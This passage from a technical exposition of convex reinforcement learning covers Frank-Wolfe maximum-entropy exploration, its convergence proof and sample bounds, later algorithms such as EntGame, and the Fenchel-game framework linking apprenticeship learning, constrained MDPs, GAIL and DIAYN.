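| 3 | 3 | 0.510, 0.236, 0.254 | 1.032 | 0.067 | 0.413 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.335, 0.318, 0.348 | 1.098 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.301, 0.386, 0.313 | 1.092 | 0.006 | 0.107 |

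Every policy the solver returns has zero entropy, but after seven steps the mixture's entropy is within 0.001 of the maximum, $\log 3\approx 1.099$. The eighth step overshoots, and with a fixed weight of 10%, the entropy keeps moving between about 1.09 and 1.10 without settling at the maximum.

The last column is the best response's average pseudo-reward minus the mixture's own. For a concave objective, this gap is never smaller than the true distance to the maximum, so we can stop once it is small enough. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026), which searches for the highest entropy within a set of possible distributions, uses the gap to decide when to stop. It also chooses each weight by a line search, taking whichever point between the old distribution and the best response has the highest entropy. With a line search, the first weight in the example would be about 30%,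 and the entropy would reach 0.993 in one step.

### The algorithm

Hazan and colleagues start from an arbitrary policy and repeat four steps. Their $F$ depends only on how often the agent visits each state $s$, so the method assigns rewards to states.

1. Estimate the state distribution of the current mixture policy. Call the estimate $\hat d_t$.
2. Set the reward of each state to the gradient at the estimate, $r_t(s)=\partial F/\partial d(s)$ at $d=\hat d_t$.
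3. Call a planner, which returns a policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that is nearly optimal for $r_t$.
4. Add $\pi_{t+1}$ to the mixture with weight $\eta$, and multiply the weights of all the older policies by $1-\eta$.

The method relies on two subroutines, which Hazan and colleagues call oracles. The planning oracle returns a policy whose average reward is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ of the best possible. The density oracle returns an estimate that is off by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ in any state.

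The reward stays fixed during each call to the planner, so Q-learning or any other standard method can do the planning. Only the outer loop has to handle the changing reward, and it does little more than bookkeeping.

Step 4 mixes whole policies because this averages their state distributions exactly, which averaging action probabilities or network weights does not do, as the triangle of six states showed. Running the final policy therefore requires storing every policy the planner returned, drawing one at random and following it to the end.

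### The proof

Here $d_t$ is the mixture's state distribution after $t$ rounds, $d^*$ is the best achievable one, and $\Delta_t=F(d^*)-F(d_t)$ is the remaining gap. Following Hazan and colleagues' notation, $\beta$ is the smoothness constant, not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Smoothness means that no entry of the gradient changes by more than $\beta$ times the largest change in any entry of the distribution, and that the second derivatives of $F$ lie between $-\beta$ and $\beta$.

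Smoothness comes in first. The new mixture is $d_{t+1}=(1-\eta)d_t+\eta\, d_{\pi_{t+1}}$, and $F$ can fall short of its linear prediction by at most $\beta/2$ times the squared length of the step. Two distributions are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so

$$F(d_{t+1})\ge F(d_t)+\eta\,\langle\nabla F(d_t),\,d_{\pi_{t+1}}-d_t\rangle-\beta\eta^2 .$$

The planner's guarantee then lets us replace the unknown $d_{\pi_{t+1}}$ by $d^*$. The planner has never seen the optimal policy, but on the reward $r_t$ its own policy scores at least as well, up to $\varepsilon_1$. The reward $r_t$ also differs from the true gradient by up to $\beta\varepsilon_0$ in each state. This error counts twice, once for each of the two policies:

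$$\langle\nabla F(d_t),d_{\pi_{t+1}}\rangle\ge\langle\nabla F(d_t),d^*\rangle-2\beta\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_1 .$$

Since $F$ is concave, it lies below its linear approximation at $d_t$, and so $\langle\nabla F(d_t),d^*-d_t\rangle\ge\Delta_t$. Putting the three facts together gives

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le(1-\eta)\Delta_t+\eta\,(2\beta\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\beta\eta).$$

Each round thus removes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap and adds back a small error. Applying the inequality $T$ times and summing the geometric series of errors gives

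$$\Delta_T\le Be^{-\eta T}+2\beta\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\beta\eta,$$

where $B$ bounds the initial gap and the size of every reward. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, Hazan and colleagues set $\varepsilon_1=0.1\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_0=\eta=0.1\varepsilon/\beta$. The last three terms then add up to $0.4\varepsilon$, and the first falls to $0.1\varepsilon$ once

$$T\ge 10\,\beta\,\varepsilon^{-1}\log(10B\varepsilon^{-1}).$$

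The total is $0.5\varepsilon$, half of what the theorem allows. For the negative squared distance to an expert's state distribution, $\beta=2$ and $B=2$, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 1,060 calls to the planner. With weights that shrink as $2/(t+2)$ and exact oracles, the same recursion gives $\Delta_T\le4\beta/(T+2)$, which reaches 0.1 in only about 80 calls.

The number of calls doesn't depend on the number of states or policies. The proof also works for a restricted class of policies, such as those a given neural network can represent, as long as the planner finds a nearly optimal policy within that class. The objective may be badly non-concave in the network's weights, but this affects only the planner, which has the same difficulty with an ordinary reward.

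The theorem is therefore conditional: if we can solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems, we can also maximise any smooth concave functional of the state distribution. With neural networks, nobody can guarantee that we can solve the ordinary problems. Huang and colleagues showed that gradient ascent may stall for a very long time even with a fixed reward. Since ordinary objectives share the difficulty of planning, someone who wants to argue that these objectives are harder has to point to the number of calls to the solver, the work needed to estimate the distribution, or the fact that the result is a mixture.

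### Entropy and its smoothed version

The theorem doesn't cover entropy directly, because entropy is not smooth. Hazan and colleagues apply the usual fix and replace it with

$$H_\sigma(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big)$$

for a small constant $\sigma$. Its gradient in state $s$ is

$$-\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big)-\frac{d(s)}{d(s)+\sigma},$$

so a state that the agent never visits earns a finite reward of $-\log\sigma$. The second derivative is $-(d+2\sigma)/(d+\sigma)^2$. Its size is greatest at $d=0$, where it equals $2/\sigma$, and so $\beta=2/\sigma$.

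The replacement changes the objective by at most $|S|\sigma$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. This follows from the inequality $\log(1+x)\le x$, which bounds each state's contribution $d\log(1+\sigma/d)$ by $\sigma$. Hazan and colleagues choose $\sigma=0.05\,\varepsilon/|S|$, so the error from smoothing is at most $0.05\varepsilon$ and $\beta=40|S|/\varepsilon$. Substituting this $\beta$ into the theorem gives

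$$T\ge\frac{400\,|S|}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{10\log|S|}{\varepsilon}.$$

The smoothing introduces $|S|$ and the second factor of $1/\varepsilon$. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives about 25 million calls to the planner, each adding a policy with a weight of one part in four million. This is a worst-case guarantee and can be far higher than necessary. For three answers and an accuracy of 0.01, the formula gives more than 80 million calls, whereas seven steps with a weight of 10% were enough in the example. The theorem establishes that the number of calls is polynomial, but gives little indication of how many a real problem needs.

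### Learning without knowing the environment

If the transition probabilities are known, both oracles are routine to compute. If they are unknown and the number of states is manageable, Hazan and colleagues build the oracles from experience. Their planner counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough, and it plans as if every other state gave the maximum reward forever. The resulting policy is either nearly optimal or likely to reach an unknown state, where it gathers new data. The transition counts carry over from one call to the next, so the planner does not have to relearn the environment when the reward changes.

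The density oracle has no such economy. In every round, it runs the current mixture for a fresh batch of episodes and counts where the agent goes. An accuracy of $\varepsilon_0$ takes about $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ episodes, which is proportional to $\beta^2/\varepsilon^2$. Over some $\beta/\varepsilon$ rounds, this adds up to $\beta^3/\varepsilon^3$. For entropy, where $\beta$ is proportional to $|S|/\varepsilon$, the full bound is

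$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{|S|^3}{\varepsilon^6}\right)$$

episodes, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. When the second term dominates, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of episodes by 64.

### Experiments on simulated robots

Hazan and colleagues tested the method on standard control tasks. The conference version of their paper uses Pendulum, a motor-driven hinged rod; Ant, a four-legged walker; and Humanoid, a two-legged one. Another version replaces Humanoid with MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The baseline in every task is an agent that acts at random.

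The planners were ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. For Pendulum, the planner was REINFORCE with a small neural network, trained for 200 episodes per round, starting from the previous round's policy. For Ant and Humanoid, it was Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, with 30 episodes of 5,000 steps per round.

Estimating the state distribution required more ad hoc methods. For Pendulum, an 8 × 8 grid over angle and speed was enough. Ant's state has 29 dimensions, so Hazan and colleagues kept its position on the floor, compressed the other 27 dimensions to five by random projection, and counted visits to the cells of the resulting grid. Humanoid's 376 dimensions were too many for a grid, so the researchers fitted a kernel density estimate, which is a smooth probability density computed from the observed states.

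In these experiments, the conference version maximises the unweighted average of $\log(d(s)+\sigma)$ over all states instead of entropy. This is a smoothed form of $-\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform}\,\|\,d)$, which Hazan and colleagues chose because it pushes the agent harder towards new states. They set $\sigma=1/\sqrt{|S|}$, which makes $\beta=1$ for any number of states. This removes the growth with $|S|$ from the bound, but the smoothing is heavy. On Pendulum's grid of 64 cells, $\sigma$ is 0.125, eight times the probability of each cell under the uniform distribution. The reward for a cell the agent never visits is then only an eighth higher than for one it visits at the uniform rate.

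The agents learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds, and the entropy of their state distribution rose steadily. As its mixture grew, Ant also reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 runs. Hazan and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and a proof of concept, which seems right. The experiments show that the loop works with planners and density estimates that carry no guarantees. But a random agent is a weak baseline, and comparing against it doesn't show whether the method explores better than other ways of rewarding novelty.

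### Fewer samples

Most of the $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples go to estimating the mixture's distribution afresh in each round. The EntGame algorithm from *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) avoids this. In each round it runs only the newest policy, for a single episode, and adds the state-action pairs it visits to a running count. The reward for a pair is $-\log$ of its share of all visits so far, after adding one imaginary visit to every pair. The planner also adds a bonus for poorly known transitions. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

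Tiapkin and colleagues derive EntGame from a game in which one player tries to predict where the other will go, but the loop is close to Frank-Wolfe with a weight of $1/t$ in round $t$. One episode gives very little information about any single policy, but the reward depends only on the average of the policies' visit distributions, which can be estimated well from all the episodes together. The imaginary visits keep the logarithm finite, so no separate $\sigma$ is needed.

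Their setting has finitely many states and actions and episodes of a fixed length, written $\ell$ here. Transition probabilities are unknown and may differ from step to step. The table gives the number of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that guarantees accuracy $\varepsilon$ with high probability. It includes Toc-UCRL2, which Wang Chi Cheung published in 2019. Tiapkin and colleagues converted the first two rows from other settings, so those rows are approximate.

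| Algorithm | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | $\ell^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^3+\lvert S\rvert^3/\varepsilon^6$ |
| Toc-UCRL2 | $\ell^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2+\ell^3\lvert S\rvert/\varepsilon^3$ |
| EntGame | $\ell^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2+\ell\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| RegEntGame | $\ell^2\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2+\ell^8\lvert S\rvert^4\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon$ |

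With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the formula for EntGame gives a value about 12 times smaller than the one for Hazan and colleagues' method at an accuracy of 0.1, and about 16,000 times smaller at 0.01.

RegEntGame first explores to build a model of the environment and then plans with an extra reward for random actions. The leading term in its sample complexity grows with $|S|$ instead of $|S|^2$, but the second term is very large. In an environment with 31 states and 20 steps, RegEntGame's formula gives a smaller number than EntGame's only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about $10^{-8}$. The improvement is of theoretical interest because it suggests that maximising entropy takes fewer samples than learning an environment well enough to plan for any reward, which takes a number of samples proportional to $|S|^2$.

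These results use a slightly different entropy. Tiapkin and colleagues compute the entropy of the agent's position at each step of the episode and add them up, whereas Hazan and colleagues average the distributions over time and take the entropy of the average. A robot that always walks through the same 20 rooms in the same order has zero entropy by the first definition and $\log 20$, the maximum, by the second. EntGame can maximize the second kind if it pools its counts over steps, and Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that its rate would be similar.

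They did pool the counts in their main test, on a chain of 31 states where each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. They computed the policy with the highest visitation entropy exactly, and it spread its visits over the states more evenly than any other policy they compared. They also looked at the entropy of the trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. This functional is also nonlinear, but it splits into a sum over steps, so a Bellman equation holds and solving one planning problem maximizes it without changing the reward. It is a disappointing exploration goal because the best policy acts uniformly at random when transitions are deterministic, and on the nearly deterministic chain the optimum was almost the same as a random agent.

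Tiapkin and colleagues have no matching lower bounds for either entropy. They conjecture that the best rate for visitation entropy is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, which would make a large further improvement possible.

### Whether entropy is the right thing to maximise

People usually use an exploring agent to collect data that should let them find a good policy once they know the real reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, cite an earlier result that maximum-entropy exploration needs a number of samples proportional to $|S|^5$ to collect such data. They prefer to maximise the sum of $\log d$ over all combinations of state, action and step, which is close to the objective Hazan and colleagues used in their experiments.

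The pseudo-reward shows why this objective gives good coverage. At the optimum $d^*$, each combination is worth $1/d^*$, so the optimal policy earns one unit from each of the $|S||A|\ell$ combinations. No other policy can earn more from this reward, or mixing it in would improve the objective. For every policy $\pi$, therefore,

$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{d_\pi(s,a,h)}{d^*(s,a,h)}\le|S||A|\ell,$$

where $h$ is the step. If some policy visits a place often, the exploring policy can't visit it too rarely, and its data will be of use in evaluating that policy.

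The logarithm causes trouble for Frank-Wolfe here as well. An earlier algorithm perturbed it to keep the gradients from changing too fast, and according to Ridel and Cohen this brings high powers of $|S|$, $|A|$ and $\ell$ into the number of rounds. They use an online learning algorithm instead, which adjusts its policy a little after each episode and copes with rewards that keep changing. The reward is $1/(c+N)$, where $N$ is the number of visits so far and $c$ is a constant. For a modest number of candidate rewards, the bound on the number of episodes is

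$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\ell^3|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ell^4|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The first term was already the best possible. The earlier algorithm's second term was $\ell^6|S|^4|A|^4/\varepsilon$. The new algorithm keeps the pseudo-reward idea but no longer uses a standard solver as a black box. The gain comes from using a solver designed for changing rewards instead of restarting an ordinary one in each round.

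In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) also object to the repeated simulation, and to discounting, which favours states that the agent reaches early. They instead maximise the entropy of the long-run distribution over state-action pairs. Their algorithm assumes that transitions are deterministic and known, which excludes robots with unknown or random dynamics. It finds a distribution and a reward that are consistent with each other by solving one fixed-point equation, which balances the flow out of each state-action pair against the flow into it. A penalty keeps the solution close to a reference policy, so the algorithm makes each solution the next reference policy and repeats until the penalty vanishes. In grid worlds, the resulting single policy explored about as well as methods that use repeated simulation, including Hazan and colleagues'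 algorithm.

### Parallel agents

A mixture policy visits different places by following different policies in different episodes. With several copies of a simulator, a team of agents can do this at the same time. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, split the entropy of a team's pooled state distribution $\bar d$ into two parts. For $m$ agents with state distributions $d_1,\dots,d_m$,

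$$H(\bar d)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m H(d_i)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathrm{KL}(d_i\,\|\,\bar d).$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual agents, and the second is their diversity. Diversity is zero if the agents are identical and $\log m$, about 1.79 for six agents, if no two ever visit the same state. A team can therefore cover a building even if each member stays in its own corner.

De Paola and colleagues train such teams by policy gradient, without Frank-Wolfe. In each round, every agent runs one short episode, and all receive the entropy of their pooled visits as their score. This rewards the expected entropy of a small sample, which is lower than the entropy of the expected distribution.

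The experiments used teams of two, four and six agents in two small grid worlds, two rooms and a maze, with 43 states each. Each world had a deterministic version and a version with random errors in movement. The baseline was a single agent trained to maximise entropy over as many episodes as the team had agents, so both collected the same amount of data. Over five runs, the teams reached higher entropy and visited more distinct states in all four settings. Each extra agent helped less as the team grew, probably because the worlds were so small.

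De Paola and colleagues also reused the data for ordinary Q-learning, with each state in turn as the goal. Q-learning succeeded for far more goals with the teams' data than with data from a single agent or a random one.

Their appendix returns to Frank-Wolfe. In their parallel version, $N$ agents each call a planner in every round, and the theorem gives a bound of

$$T\ge\frac{10\,\beta\,|S|}{N\varepsilon}\log\frac{10B}{\varepsilon}$$

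rounds. De Paola and colleagues present the factor $1/N$ as a speed-up, but the factor $|S|$ is absent from the original theorem. The new bound is lower only if there are more agents than states. For six agents and 43 states, it is about seven times higher.

The factor $1/N$ is doubtful. The proof bounds the squared length of the team's average step by $1/N^2$ times the sum of the agents' squared steps. If all the agents choose the same policy, the true value is $N$ times larger than this bound. That case is hard to avoid, because every agent receives the gradient at the same mixture, and identical planners with the same reward will return the same policy. The experiments support training agents to differ, but the parallel Frank-Wolfe scheme has no mechanism to make them differ.

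## The case that reward is enough: convex problems as a game between a policy and a reward-setter

Frank-Wolfe needs a nearly optimal policy for each reward before it moves to the next. Zahavy and colleagues show that a weaker solver is enough. They describe training as a game between a policy player, which chooses policies, and a reward-setter, which chooses rewards. The average of the policies approaches the optimum if both players perform well enough over many rounds. Any algorithm that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems can therefore act as the policy player. In the phrase "Reward is enough" from their title, "reward" means a sequence of rewards that changes during training.

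### Fenchel duality and the game

A concave function lies on or below all of its tangent lines, and at each point one of them touches it. So its value at a point is the lowest value that any tangent line takes there. For example, the tangent to $-\tfrac12x^2$ with slope $z$ is the line $zx+\tfrac12z^2$, and

$$-\tfrac12x^2=\min_z\big\{zx+\tfrac12z^2\big\}.$$

The minimum is at $z=-x$, which is the derivative. For a concave functional of the occupancy measure, the same statement reads

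$$F(d)=\min_z\big\{\langle z,d\rangle-F^*(z)\big\},$$

where $F^*$ is the Fenchel dual, also called the conjugate, and $-F^*(z)$ is the constant term of the tangent with slope $z$. In the example, $F^*(z)=-\tfrac12z^2$. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, list the conjugates of several common functions. Restated for a concave $F$, their entry for the KL divergence implies that $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has the dual $-\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{-z}]$.

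This form confines the nonlinearity to $F^*(z)$, which does not contain $d$. Maximising over the set $\mathcal{K}$ of achievable occupancy measures gives

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}}F(d)=\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}}\min_z\big\{\langle z,d\rangle-F^*(z)\big\}=\min_z\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}}\big\{\langle z,d\rangle-F^*(z)\big\}.$$

The second equality follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies because the expression in braces is linear in $d$ and convex in $z$, and both variables range over convex sets.

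When $z$ is fixed, $F^*(z)$ is a constant, so the policy player only has to maximise $\langle z,d\rangle$, the ordinary return under the reward $z$. The reward-setter chooses $z$ to minimise the full objective, including $F^*(z)$. Zahavy and colleagues prove that training once on the best single $z$ does not work in general, so the two players have to play repeatedly.

### The meta-algorithm and its guarantee

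Zahavy and colleagues adapt a procedure that Jacob Abernethy and Jun-Kun Wang published in 2017. In each of $K$ rounds, the reward-setter chooses a reward $z_k$ based on the policies so far, and the policy player returns a policy with occupancy measure $d_k$. The output is an equal-weight mixture of all $K$ policies, and its occupancy measure is the average $\bar d$ of the $d_k$. Zahavy and colleagues call this a meta-algorithm because it does not specify how each player chooses.

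The guarantee depends on each player's average regret, which is how much worse the player does per round than if it had repeated the single choice that was best in hindsight. Let $\epsilon_K$ bound the policy player's average regret and $\delta_K$ bound the reward-setter's. Let $v$ be the average of $\langle z_k,d_k\rangle-F^*(z_k)$ over the rounds.

The reward-setter's results are within $\delta_K$ of those of the best fixed reward, so

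$$v\le\min_z\big\{\langle z,\bar d\rangle-F^*(z)\big\}+\delta_K=F(\bar d)+\delta_K.$$

The policy player did at least as well as the optimal policy would have done on the same rewards, up to $\epsilon_K$. In every round, the optimal policy would have scored at least $F(d^*)$, because every tangent lies on or above $F$. Hence $v\ge F(d^*)-\epsilon_K$, and combining the two bounds gives

$$F(d^*)-F(\bar d)\le\epsilon_K+\delta_K.$$

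Many online learning algorithms have an average regret of at most $c/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds, for some constant $c$. If both players use such an algorithm, the error is at most $2c/\sqrt K$. With $c=1$, 400 rounds are enough to bring the error down to 0.1, and 40,000 are enough for 0.01.

*No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) uses the same argument as a general framework for convex optimisation. Some pairs of players converge faster than $1/\sqrt K$. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (Abernethy, Lai and colleagues, 2018) proves a rate of $1/K^2$ for a particular class of games and applies it to a case of Frank-Wolfe.

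Unlike the proof for Frank-Wolfe, this one doesn't use smoothness. The objective $\min(\pi(A),\pi(B))$ has no functional derivative at its optimum, the even split, but maximizing it can still be written as this game. The objective equals the minimum of $w\,\pi(A)+(1-w)\,\pi(B)$ over $w$ between 0 and 1, so the reward-setter only has to choose $w$.

### Choosing the reward

The simplest reward-setter is follow-the-leader, which chooses whatever reward would have been best against all the policies so far. In round $k$, it minimises

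$$\sum_{j<k}\big(\langle z,d_j\rangle-F^*(z)\big)=(k-1)\big(\langle z,\bar d_{k-1}\rangle-F^*(z)\big),$$

where $\bar d_{k-1}$ is the average occupancy measure of the first $k-1$ policies. By Fenchel duality, the minimiser is $\nabla F(\bar d_{k-1})$. Follow-the-leader therefore amounts to using the pseudo-reward at the average occupancy measure, and no one has to compute $F^*$.

Suppose the policy player then returns the best response to this reward. Its regret is zero or less, because choosing the best policy for each reward does at least as well as using any one policy for all of them. The new policy enters the average with weight $1/k$, so this is Frank-Wolfe with a step size that shrinks over time.

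Suppose the expert answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the objective is the negative squared distance from the expert. If the policy player starts with A, the pseudo-rewards are −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so it answers B in the second round. The average is now half A and half B, and the pseudo-rewards become 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B. The policy player answers A in the next eight rounds, and after ten rounds the average matches the expert exactly.

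Follow-the-leader can do badly when $F$ has kinks, because the best reward in hindsight may jump back and forth between rounds. Online mirror descent instead adjusts the previous reward a little in the direction that would have been better in the last round. Its average regret is of order $1/\sqrt K$ under standard conditions.

### The average converges, but the last policy may not

In the example, the tenth policy always answers A, so on its own it doesn't match the expert. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) describes the same problem in games like this one, where the players' latest choices often cycle or diverge while their averages converge.

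This makes the guarantee inconvenient for neural networks because, as with Frank-Wolfe, it requires storing the network from every round. *ReLOAD* (2023) addresses the problem for constrained MDPs with optimistic gradient steps, which use a prediction of the other player's next move. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that the policy itself converges under two methods, one with optimistic steps and one with an added regularisation term. Neither result covers general concave objectives.

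### Older algorithms as instances

Zahavy and colleagues show that several well-known methods are versions of the meta-algorithm. The table lists some of their examples, restated as maximisation problems, where $d_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure.

| Method or problem | Objective | Reward-setter | Policy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning | $-\lVert d-d_E\rVert_2^2$ | Follow-the-leader | Best response |
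| Apprenticeship learning, largest error | $-\lVert d-d_E\rVert_\infty$ | Mirror descent | Best response |
| Maximum-entropy exploration | $H(d)$ | Follow-the-leader | Best response |
| Constrained MDPs | $\langle r,d\rangle$ with a limit on $\langle c,d\rangle$ | Mirror descent | Gradual updates |
| GAIL | Similarity to the expert | Follow-the-leader | Gradual updates |

In apprenticeship learning, an agent imitates an expert whose reward is unknown. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed two algorithms for this in 2004. Their projection algorithm is essentially Frank-Wolfe. It rewards the learner with $d_E-\bar d$, which is positive where the learner goes less often than the expert. Their max-margin algorithm also recalculates the weights of all earlier policies each round, so it can discard poor early ones. This variant of Frank-Wolfe reduces the error by a constant factor per round when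 the objective is smooth and curved enough, which would explain why Abbeel and Ng saw it converge faster.

If the objective is a plain distance instead of its square, the game becomes

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{K}}\;\min_{\lVert z\rVert_*\le1}\;\langle z,\,d-d_E\rangle,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm. The reward-setter looks for the reward on which the learner falls furthest behind the expert. Once the learner has nearly caught up on every reward in the allowed set, it does about as well as the expert on the true reward too, if that reward belongs to the set.

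In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises a reward $r$ while keeping an average cost $\langle c,d\rangle$ below a limit. The standard method gives the agent the reward $r-\mu c$ and raises the multiplier $\mu$ when the cost exceeds the limit. Nachum and Dai derive this method from Fenchel duality.

Suppose action A earns 1 and costs 1, action B earns and costs nothing, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. If the multiplier $\mu$ is below 1, the best response is always A, which breaks the limit. If $\mu$ is above 1, the best response is always B, which earns nothing. The solution is an equal average of the two. Follow-the-leader is unsuitable for choosing $\mu$ because the best multiplier in hindsight is infinite while the average cost exceeds the limit. Mirror descent instead raises $\mu$ gradually. Zahavy and colleagues extend the method to several convex constraints at once. They also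 suggest a version in which a third player sets the multipliers, but leave its regret analysis open.

GAIL, or generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Write $m$ for the average of $d$ and $d_E$. The objective is then $-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,m)-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(d_E\,\|\,m)$. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, its pseudo-reward is

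$$-\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d(s,a)+d_E(s,a)},$$

and the fraction is the probability that an ideal discriminator assigns to the agent. If the agent visits a state-action pair three times as often as the expert, the reward is 0.29. If the expert visits it three times as often as the agent, the reward is 1.39. In practice, GAIL's discriminator only approximates this probability, and nobody has proved a regret bound for its neural network policy.

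*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* uses a similar game for language models.

### Why DIAYN falls outside the guarantee

DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", trains a set of policies called skills to visit different states. Its objective is the average KL divergence from each skill's state distribution to the skills' average distribution. Zahavy and colleagues point out that this has the same form as GAIL's objective but the opposite sign. GAIL is a convex MDP because it minimises a convex function, whereas DIAYN maximises one.

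The pseudo-reward still exists and is the reward that DIAYN already uses. Skill $i$ receives $\log p(i\mid s)-\log p(i)$ in state $s$, which is higher in states that better identify skill $i$. But averaging solutions can now reduce diversity. Suppose there are two skills and two rooms. If skill 1 always goes left and skill 2 always goes right, the diversity is $\log2$. Swapping the skills gives an equally good solution. In the average of the two solutions, both skills visit both rooms equally often, and the diversity is zero.

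For such objectives, the game still bounds the optimum, which is at least the value of $F$ at the average policy and at most the value of the game. If training spends equal time on the two solutions in the example, these bounds are 0 and $\log 2$, and we can tell little from them about how good the output is. De Paola and colleagues maximise the entropy of a team's pooled state distribution, which is concave even though it includes DIAYN's diversity, because it also includes the average entropy of the individual agents, which offsets the diversity's convexity.

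### How many samples the game needs

In each round, the policy player can either solve that round's problem from scratch or make one small update. Zahavy and colleagues analyse both options in MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

Suppose that the reward-setter's average regret falls as $1/K$ over $K$ rounds, which is possible under favourable conditions. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. If the policy player solves round $k$ to an accuracy of $1/k$, that round needs about $k^2$ samples, and the total number of samples is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. If the reward-setter's regret falls only as $1/\sqrt K$, the total is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

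For single updates, they adapt UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a set of transition models consistent with its data and plans for the most favourable one. The new version takes its reward from the reward-setter instead of estimating it, and computes a new policy at every step. The original proof carries over almost unchanged, since its main difficulty is the unknown transitions. The number of steps is of order

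$$\frac{D^2|S|^2|A|}{\delta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, and $D$ is the MDP's diameter, a measure of how long the agent needs to get from one state to another.

Zahavy and colleagues warn that both analyses assume the reward-setter knows the true occupancy measure, so the $1/\varepsilon^2$ is not directly comparable to the same rate in ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, the reward-setter has to estimate the occupancy measure, and doing this from new episodes in every round brings the total back to about $1/\varepsilon^3$ episodes. They conjecture that $1/\varepsilon^2$ is possible if the algorithm learns a transition model from all its data and computes the occupancy measure from the model. Later work supports this conjecture. EntGame, which also reuses its data, has a leading term of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for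 entropy, and Lin and colleagues credit a 2025 algorithm by Moreno and colleagues with the same rate for general concave objectives in small state spaces.

The bound also scales poorly with $\delta$. Lowering the permitted failure rate from 10% to 1% multiplies it by at least 100, though Zahavy and colleagues expect that a better proof would make the increase logarithmic. They also assume that rewards are bounded, so entropy needs smoothing here too.

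### Experiments with deep networks

Zahavy and colleagues tested the approach on Deep Sea, a task in which only one sequence of actions leads to the single positive reward. The agent had to maximise this reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure above half the maximum possible. They used Impala, a standard actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its value, and estimated the occupancy measure by counting visits.

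Plain Impala did poorly on the task. With the entropy constraint, it performed about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which uses an ensemble of networks to track its uncertainty. This surprised Zahavy and colleagues, since their agent does not track uncertainty. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept, with a basic agent and no tuning. It supports the entropy constraint as a way to explore, but it is a weak test of the theorem because it compares the agents on task success rather than distance from the optimum of a convex problem.

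In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) used the gradient of a diversity objective as a reward for simulated robots. Each policy in a set also had to earn close to the best possible ordinary reward, and a multiplier adjusted the balance between the two rewards. Given a simple reward for standing, a two-legged walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. The objective grows with the squared distance between policies, so the method again maximises a convex function, and the guarantee does not apply. The experiments show that a standard training program can use such rewards productively, but not that it finds the most diverse set.

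### Whether nonlinearity matters to deep actor-critic methods

Milosevic and Scherf (2025) go further in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that, as long as the objective is differentiable, its form does not affect whether deep on-policy actor-critic methods can solve the problem. With a neural network policy, even an ordinary reward gives a non-concave problem, so these methods already work by making small local improvements, which depend only on the derivative of the objective at the current policy.

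They make this precise with mirror descent, applied here to the policy instead of the reward. Each update maximises

$$\langle\nabla F(d_k),\,d-d_k\rangle-\tfrac1\eta D(d\,\|\,d_k),$$

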